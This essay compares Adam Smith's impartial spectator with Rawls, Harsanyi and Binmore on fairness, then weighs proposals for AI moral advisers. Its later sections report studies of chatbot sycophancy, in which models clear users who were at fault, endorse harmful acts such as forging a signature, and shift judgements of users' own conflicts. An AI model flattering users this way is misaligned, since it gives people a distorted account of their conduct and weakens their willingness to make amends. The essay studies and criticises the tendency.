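In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to a sympathetic spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and tries to satisfy them as fully as possible overall. One person can sensibly treat his own desires this way, as when he accepts an hour's pain at the dentist to avoid a month of pain later. When the spectator does the same for a whole society, one person gets the pain and somebody else gets the benefit. Rawls complained that this merges separate people into one.

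Rawls was criticising classical utilitarianism, which maximises total happiness. Harsanyi's observer is slightly different, since he expects to live only one of the lives and is gambling on which. Rawls rejected this gamble too. He thought that people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own place in society, should ignore probabilities and make the worst position as good as possible.

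Sayre-McCord thinks that Rawls did much to spread the belief that Smith's spectator supports utilitarianism, though Rawls saw that this depends on which qualities the spectator has. Ben-Moshe replies to Rawls that Smith's spectator does not merge people into one, which is clearly correct for most of Smith's book. The spectator enters into one person's feelings at a time and asks whether each feeling suits its cause. He shares a murder victim's resentment but cannot share the murderer's motive. He never weighs the murderer's satisfaction against the victim's suffering.

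One passage in Part VI fits Rawls's reading better. Smith writes there that a patriot who dies for his country sees himself as the impartial spectator sees him, as one of a multitude and bound to sacrifice himself for the greater number. The spectator does take numbers into account here, but the patriot is giving up his own life, and the spectator is correcting his preference for himself. It would take a further argument to show that the spectator lets some people sacrifice others whenever that raises the total.

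### Empathy without sympathy

Binmore's direct remarks on Smith are brief and not very accurate. In "Naturalizing Harsanyi and Rawls", his chapter in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, he credits Smith with an "ideal observer" whose preferences are "some kind of average or aggregate" of everyone's. That description fits Harsanyi's theory much better than Smith's, and it doesn't fit Firth's observer either. Binmore traces empathetic preferences to Harsanyi and other social choice theorists, such as Patrick Suppes and Kenneth Arrow, not to Smith.

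Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, reports that Binmore follows Hume and Smith in thinking that altruism matters little to the problems of modern society. Hume is the larger influence. In *Natural Justice* (2005), the popular account of his theory, Binmore quotes Hume more than any other author, according to *Binmore's Humeanism* (2006).

Binmore uses "sympathy" more narrowly than Smith did, to mean identifying with someone so closely that one no longer separates that person's preferences from one's own. He uses "empathy" to mean only the ability to work out how things look to somebody else. A poker player needs empathy to guess when an opponent will fold, and can use it to win the opponent's money.

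People also have empathetic preferences, which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. Binmore's example is preferring to be Eve wearing a fig leaf to being Adam eating an apple. This preference takes into account that Eve is modest and that Adam likes apples but does not mind being naked. If someone empathises fully and has consistent preferences, those preferences imply a rate of exchange between Adam's utility and Eve's. Suppose this person regards a gain of 3 units for Adam as worth the same as a gain of 2 for Eve. Adam's and Eve's social indices are then 3 and 2, and dividing each one's gain by their index puts both gains on the same scale.

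### Fairness as a way to choose an equilibrium

Binmore needs these indices because he thinks that people use fairness to choose among the many stable ways they could cooperate. An arrangement is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only his own behaviour. Two people who meet once may have no cooperative equilibrium, but if they expect to keep meeting, each can punish a cheat by withdrawing his help later. In the early 1950s several game theorists proved that such threats make a huge number of cooperative arrangements stable, provided that people are patient and can observe each other, a result known as the folk theorem. A group then has to settle on one of these arrangements, as drivers have to settle on one side of the road.

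Our forager ancestors had no leader to choose for them. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, suggests that fairness evolved as a way to choose without one, beginning with shared food. Vampire bats die if they go several nights without blood, and a hungry bat begs from its roostmates. Even unrelated bats will regurgitate some blood for it, especially if it has helped them before. Two human foragers who agree to share are likewise insuring each other, and they bargain behind a real veil of uncertainty because neither knows who will be lucky tomorrow.

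For this to become fairness in general, people had to imagine being someone else as well as being unlucky themselves. Binmore guesses that they learned to weigh other people's interests within the family, where evolution favours caring about a full cousin one-eighth as much as oneself, and then extended the habit to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives. Kinship doesn't set a weight for strangers, so culture had to supply one, called a social index. Binmore thinks we pick up these indices by unconsciously copying people we admire.

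The agreement people would reach behind the veil depends on whether anyone will enforce it. If a government can enforce it, Binmore accepts Harsanyi's argument, and the agreement maximises the sum of people's utilities after each is divided by that person's index. If nobody can, whoever does badly when the veil lifts will demand another draw. The only agreement that survives gives both people equal gains after the same division. Binmore calls this the egalitarian solution and thinks our ancestors used it. Psychologists have found some support for it in experiments where people judged a division fair if each person's gain was proportional to his worth.

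### The Meeting Game

Ślepowroński reproduces an example from *Natural Justice* that shows how the solutions differ. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places, which they value differently. If they fail to agree, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2, so each person's gain is whatever he or she gets above that amount.

| Place | Adam | Eve | Sum | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
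| 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 | −4 | 34 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 42 | 2 | 34 | 68 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 50 | 12 | 32 | 384 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 51 | 15 | 30 | 450 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 52 | 18 | 28 | 504 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 54 | 24 | 24 | 576 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 56 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 36 | 16 | 576 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 52 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 42 | −2 | – |

If Adam and Eve have equal indices, a utilitarian picks place 8, where the sum is 58. An egalitarian picks place 6, where each gains 24. If the two bargained with equal skill and no thought of fairness, they would choose place 7, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains.

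Now suppose Adam's index is 3 and Eve's is 2. At place 7, his gain of 30 divided by 3 and her gain of 20 divided by 2 both equal 10. The egalitarian solution therefore moves to place 7, so the fair outcome is now the one bargaining would have produced anyway.

Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, argues that the social indices used to compare Adam's and Eve's interests drift over time, and his chapter in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues explains why. If people could get more from a fair division by comparing these interests at a different rate, those who did so would prosper, others would imitate them, and the common standard would shift. It would stop shifting only when nobody could gain this way, and Binmore shows that everyone then gets exactly what open bargaining would have given them. He accepts that, given enough time, the effect of social evolution is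 "to leach out all moral content" from the procedure.

The example shows where the drift would end, but it is not evidence that the drift occurs. For any place where both people gain, some pair of indices will make that place look fair. Indices of 9 and 14, for example, would make place 5 look fair. The utilitarian rule permits place 7 but does not single it out, because with indices of 3 and 2 the utilitarian sum is 22⅓ at every place from 3 to 8.

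A higher index helps a person under the egalitarian rule and harms him under the utilitarian rule. If Adam's index is 2 and Eve's is 1, no place gives exactly equal gains after each gain is divided by the index. The egalitarian rule then makes the smaller of the two divided gains as large as possible, which takes Adam from place 6 to place 8 and raises his payoff from 28 to 40. The utilitarian rule takes him from place 8 to place 3 and lowers his payoff from 40 to 16. Ślepowroński states these effects the other way round because he multiplies by the index where Binmore divides.

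On Binmore's account, fairness still affects the outcome whenever circumstances change faster than the indices. Suppose two new places open, one worth 40 to Adam and 26 to Eve, and the other worth 64 to Adam and 18 to Eve. Hard bargaining would lead to the second, where the product of their gains is 960 rather than 864. But people who still use indices of 3 for Adam and 2 for Eve will choose the first, where each person's gain divided by their index is 12. Until the indices adjust, Eve does better than her bargaining power would allow.

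### Objections to Binmore

Robert Sugden, an economist who shares Binmore's admiration for Hume, doubts that anything so elaborate evolved. In his comment on Binmore's lecture, he takes up Binmore's own example of drivers deciding who gives way. Sugden says that the first driver to reach a crossroads goes first. He follows this rule because he expects other drivers to follow it, and he thinks it unfair when someone doesn't. Nobody has to imagine a bargain behind a veil. In his reply, Binmore agrees that conventions grow gradually but insists that fairness norms are special, and he does not return to the crossroads. Sugden's explanation of that case is simpler, but it works less well for a new problem that no convention covers, which is where Binmore most needs his theory.

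Sugden's other objection, in *Beyond Sympathy and Empathy* (2002), is that what Smith called fellow-feeling is not a preference. A preference ranks alternatives, while fellow-feeling is a feeling that one person has in response to another's. This does little to weaken Harsanyi's or Binmore's theory, since both need only the rankings, but it counts against treating either man as Smith's heir. Harsanyi's third step requires the observer to accept other people's preferences as they are, so he has to accept a touchy man's anger, whereas Smith's spectator can judge it excessive.

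In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright argues that Binmore cannot explain why a sense of justice evolved. Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves, so foragers must have watched each other closely enough to stop anyone from taking without giving. But if they could do that, Seabright says, intuitions about justice would have given them no advantage. Binmore's answer is that people need fairness to choose among the many stable arrangements that watching could enforce. This explains coordination well, but it explains less well why people feel indignant about unfairness, since they could also have settled on an arrangement with a simple rule such as "first come, first served."

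Ślepowroński accepts Binmore's account for the sake of argument and considers its implications for policy. Binmore wants people to use the veil of ignorance for large social reforms, as they already do when sharing out the washing-up. Yet Binmore himself warns against generalising from small, close-knit groups to whole societies. He also does not compare fairness with other ways of coordinating large numbers of people, such as markets, laws and hierarchies. If fairness is a habit suited to foragers, his theory may explain why egalitarian policies appeal to us without giving any reason to adopt them. Ślepowroński would keep fairness for local matters and leave the rest to other institutions.

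He also points out that Binmore's egalitarian solution need not be very equal. Rawls wanted the veil to hide people's status, but Binmore's social indices bring status back in. Binmore would not deny this, since he says fairness evolved to balance power and cannot replace it. He thinks campaigning against slavery would have achieved nothing in the ancient world, where even Aristotle believed that nature had made foreigners slaves. Smith, discussing the same period, said custom could not excuse the killing of infants. Binmore can dislike such a practice and try to change it, but if people's social indices have adjusted to it, his theory gives him no grounds for calling it unfair.

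## Proposals to use an AI system as the impartial spectator

People are prone to self-deception when they judge their own conduct, and nobody can consult Firth's ideal observer, so some writers have suggested consulting an AI system instead. Tomczak (2023) makes this proposal most directly in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*.

### Tomczak's argument

Tomczak begins with three common criticisms of Smith: the spectator we imagine comes from the society around us and shares that society's biases; Smith gives no clear procedure for consulting the spectator and reaching a decision; and we can't tell in advance whether its verdict is justified.

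Tomczak thinks a machine might reduce the bias, because it could learn from far more societies and situations than anyone meets in a lifetime. It might also supply the missing procedure, since people know how to ask a computer a question, provided that they can also ask for its reasons and challenge them. It doesn't help with justification, because he sees no way to tell which is right if the machine's judgment conflicts with our conscience. One solution is to judge acts by their consequences, which he recognises would abandon Smith. The other is to build a machine that understands emotions well enough for true sympathy, which he says nobody knows how to do.

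Tomczak worries that Smith's spectator is not supposed to be external. He answers that the spectator we imagine is already a substitute for a perfect judge, so we may as well use another substitute to help it. He could have answered more simply that the spectator in much of Smith's book is an actual onlooker, and that asking an outsider is ordinary.

Tomczak suggests two designs. In one, a person who suspects that he is biased questions an outside adviser and remains responsible for what he does. In the other, a decision-making system contains a set of moral agents, each dealing with one kind of ethical problem, and has to consult them before it acts. For example, a system that allocates hospital beds might consult one agent about consent and another about favouritism. The main system would have to recognise which agents a case calls for, and Tomczak doesn't explain how. This recognition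 is much of the difficulty, because anyone who can see that an apparent insult is really a warning about a dangerous liar has already made most of the moral judgement. Tomczak also compares the agents to a list of Kant's maxims, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the spectator exists to avoid relying on a fixed set of rules.

The paper describes no working system and reports no experiment. It predates today's models, and several of its technical premises no longer hold. Tomczak's examples of AI include recommendation engines and sales forecasts that broke down when the pandemic changed what people bought. He says AI fails spectacularly when anything out of the ordinary happens, and that no car can drive itself without human assistance. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, though remote staff still help when the cars get stuck. Chatbots discuss personal conflicts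 that nobody prepared them for and give reasons for their answers. He also calls machines deterministic and "coded by humans", but chatbots get most of their behaviour from training and can answer the same question differently each time. These changes don't affect his point that people remain responsible for what their machines do.

### An adviser that starts from the user's values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start from Firth instead of Smith. They imagine software that helps people live up to their own principles. For example, someone who cares about animal welfare often can't find out in a supermarket which eggs really are free range. The software would ask him what he values, gather the facts and rank his options by how well they fit those values.

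Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu's AI adviser collects only the facts that the user's values make relevant. The adviser is consistent, has no emotions, and favours no one unless the user tells it to. Firth's last condition is that the observer be a normal person "in other respects". Software is not a normal person, so Giubilini and Savulescu say that the user and the adviser meet this condition together.

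They accept that this makes the advice partly relative. Each recommendation means "if these are your principles, do this". Two people with opposed principles could receive opposite advice about the same act and both be advised correctly, a result Firth designed his theory to exclude.

The adviser differs even more from Smith's spectator. Suppose the insulted man at dinner believes that he must avenge every slight. The adviser accepts this belief and works out how best to act on it, whereas Smith's spectator asks whether so much anger suits the insult. The adviser resembles Harsanyi's observer in accepting people's values as they are, but it serves one person and doesn't average everyone's utilities.

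Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of moral experts choose basic "moral filters" so that the adviser never recommends killing or stealing, even in the rare cases where these might be justified. The filters would stop it from recommending a duel, but probably not from recommending a lifelong grudge.

Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser would lead people to reconsider their values. If it told a utilitarian to give away most of his income, he might settle on giving a third, or decide that he was not a utilitarian after all. This is a good way to find out what one's principles imply, but it works only when the advice conflicts with the user's intuitions. Someone whose intuitions are as vengeful as his principles will notice nothing wrong. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that the user would assess the advice by the same standards he had given the adviser.

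In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also want to use AI to correct ignorance, confusion and bias. They propose a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods for building human morality into a machine, and try it on the question of who should receive a donated kidney.

### What the adviser knows

An AI adviser can draw on far more information than any onlooker about law, medicine or the customs of other countries. But its information about the quarrel itself, including the motives and feelings that Smith's spectator has to judge, usually comes from only one side. A third guest at dinner may know much less about the world, but he heard the whole exchange. Smith's onlookers side against an angry stranger until they learn what provoked him. A chatbot is in the opposite position, because it often receives only the angry man's explanation.

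Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share their adviser with partners and close friends, so that it also took those people's values into account. That would work for choosing a restaurant, but it is less promising in a serious dispute, where the other person may not want to cooperate.

### Whether chatbots side with their users

A chatbot may favor its users in their quarrels, even though it has no money or reputation to lose in them. The company behind it wants people to come back, and developers train models partly on what users like. Researchers call the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much "sycophancy."

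Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the top-ranked comment blamed the poster, the models cleared the poster 42% of the time on average, with a range from 18% to 65%. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top-ranked commenter replied that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

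*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that eleven models of about the same generation endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of such cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature.

The same study tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were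 larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had been criticised.

Participants trusted the flattering replies more and often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

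Both studies treat the forum's verdict as the standard, but the forum may be wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people about posts where the top comment and a model both blamed the poster. In 27% of cases, these readers still thought the poster was not in the wrong. A model's disagreement with the forum may therefore be a difference of judgment rather than a mistake.

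Isley and colleagues instead gave each model the same conflict twice, once as the poster told it and once as a neutral third-person account, and compared its verdicts. A case scores 1 if the model blames the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blames him less, and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. An average above 0.5 means the model favours whoever is asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all released in 2026, scored between 0.47 and 0.50. An older model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.56.

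This is encouraging, but the newer models still often differ from the forum. Of about 1,900 posts where the forum blamed the poster, each of the three newer models clearly blamed the poster in only about half. In the rest, the models sometimes gave a mixed verdict rather than clearing the poster.

An average near 0.5 on this test could result from shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. The neutral version also relies on the poster's account of the conflict, so the test can detect favouritism towards the person asking but not the effect of what he left out. Isley and colleagues warn that they tested only one kind of influence and that the models may not be independent in general.

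The favouritism returned when Isley and colleagues told two of the models to be more receptive, for instance by acknowledging the user's point of view and stressing common ground. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Smith observed that we expect more indulgence from a friend than from a stranger, and asking for a friendlier manner seems to have produced some of that indulgence. When the models reached a verdict first and then rewrote it in a more receptive style, Claude scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50.

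A judge can therefore respond sympathetically and still reach an independent verdict. Readers in the study also preferred criticism that acknowledged the poster's side, even when they agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

### Feeling and borrowed prejudice

Smith's spectator judges by sharing feelings, but Giubilini and Savulescu think an adviser would be better off without emotions. They see emotions largely as shortcuts that draw our attention to possible wrongs and spare us complicated reasoning. These shortcuts can mislead, as when disgust makes people condemn homosexuality, and software could do the reasoning properly instead.

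This answers people who use feelings as a substitute for calculation, but for Smith the spectator's feeling is itself the standard, and no better calculation underlies it. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the adviser could not replace the feeling of approval with which a person accepts a moral judgement. Tomczak is closer to Smith in holding that true sympathy requires understanding emotions.

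A machine might still predict what an impartial spectator would feel without feeling anything. Smith describes something similar in people: a busy passer-by can approve of a stranger's grief without sharing it, because he relies on past experience. A chatbot has no such experience, so it relies on an enormous record of other people's, including their sympathies and prejudices.

Tomczak warns that an AI with no knowledge from outside our society could create a "self-reinforcing loop", in which its suggestions amplify the faults in our own judgements. More varied training data would help correct the peculiarities of one society but not prejudices that most societies share. A model trained only on the writings of slaveholders would probably approve of slavery. If its developers added the writings of abolitionists, they would still need some way to decide which view should prevail. Tomczak asks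 how the machine would know which circumstances to learn from, but has no answer. A machine that only predicts the usual reaction would not make Ben-Moshe's move from a society's spectator to a universal one, which depends on imagining oneself in the victim's place.

The forum posts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer could train a model to always agree with the top comment. The model would score perfectly on the first test of flattery, but it would also learn the forum's prejudices.

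In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a list of 37 moral considerations, one of which is to judge as a spectator who is not directly involved. They cite Raphael's book on Smith for this one. The model selects the considerations that seem relevant and then reasons from them in the user's language. With additional training, this method raised scores on moral dilemmas in six languages by an average of 3.71 points out of 100, but the list alone did not reliably help. The correct answer to each dilemma depends on the values of a character described alongside it, so the test rewards judging as that character would. This is closer to what Giubilini and Savulescu want than to Smith's impartiality.

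### Whether a person can hand over the judgement

The Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* opposes using an AI system as the impartial spectator, however good the system is. It argues that people develop a conscience by repeatedly stepping outside themselves and struggling with their own pride and resentment, and that someone who asks a chatbot for the verdict misses this practice. The essay warns that such people may end up able to receive moral judgements but unable to make them.

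The author is happy to use AI for information, and a chatbot may well explain to a four-year-old why the ocean is salty better than a parent would. But if the child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the author thinks the parent should struggle through an answer, because both parent and child learn from the attempt.

Much of this is faithful to Smith, who thought people acquire self-command through practice. It also fits his distinction between praise and praiseworthiness, since a person who only wants a chatbot to approve of him has not yet asked whether he deserves it. But the essay overstates its case when it claims that Smith insisted on keeping the process internal. Smith thought we learn to judge ourselves from the reactions of real people and still need their opinions when we are unsure. The essay also quotes him on letting every man pursue "his own interest his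 own way", but that phrase comes from *The Wealth of Nations*, where he is discussing economic freedom.

The essay also gives no evidence that relying on AI weakens moral judgement over time. Its examples, which include drivers who follow Google Maps along dangerous routes and students who hand in a chatbot's work as their own, show that people defer to software. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the habit damages their conscience.

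Tomczak would reply that an AI adviser can supplement the inner spectator without replacing it. He wants people to consult the adviser when they know their own judgement is unreliable, but still make the decision themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu likewise leave the user free to reject the advice. This seems reasonable, since asking a sensible friend for an opinion does not normally damage a person's conscience.

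People who are deceiving themselves seldom know that they need help, and even those who ask for it may not treat the answer as just one opinion. An adviser that supplements judgement can still distort it. The participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were free to disagree with the chatbot, yet a single conversation affected how they saw a conflict from their own lives.

An AI adviser might do less harm if it gave no verdict. Flattering replies in those experiments were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is what someone in a quarrel most needs to imagine. An adviser could describe how the quarrel might look from the other side and leave the user to judge his own conduct. He would then have better information, but would still do the work that the Cosmos Institute wants to protect. The experiments did not test an adviser of this kind.
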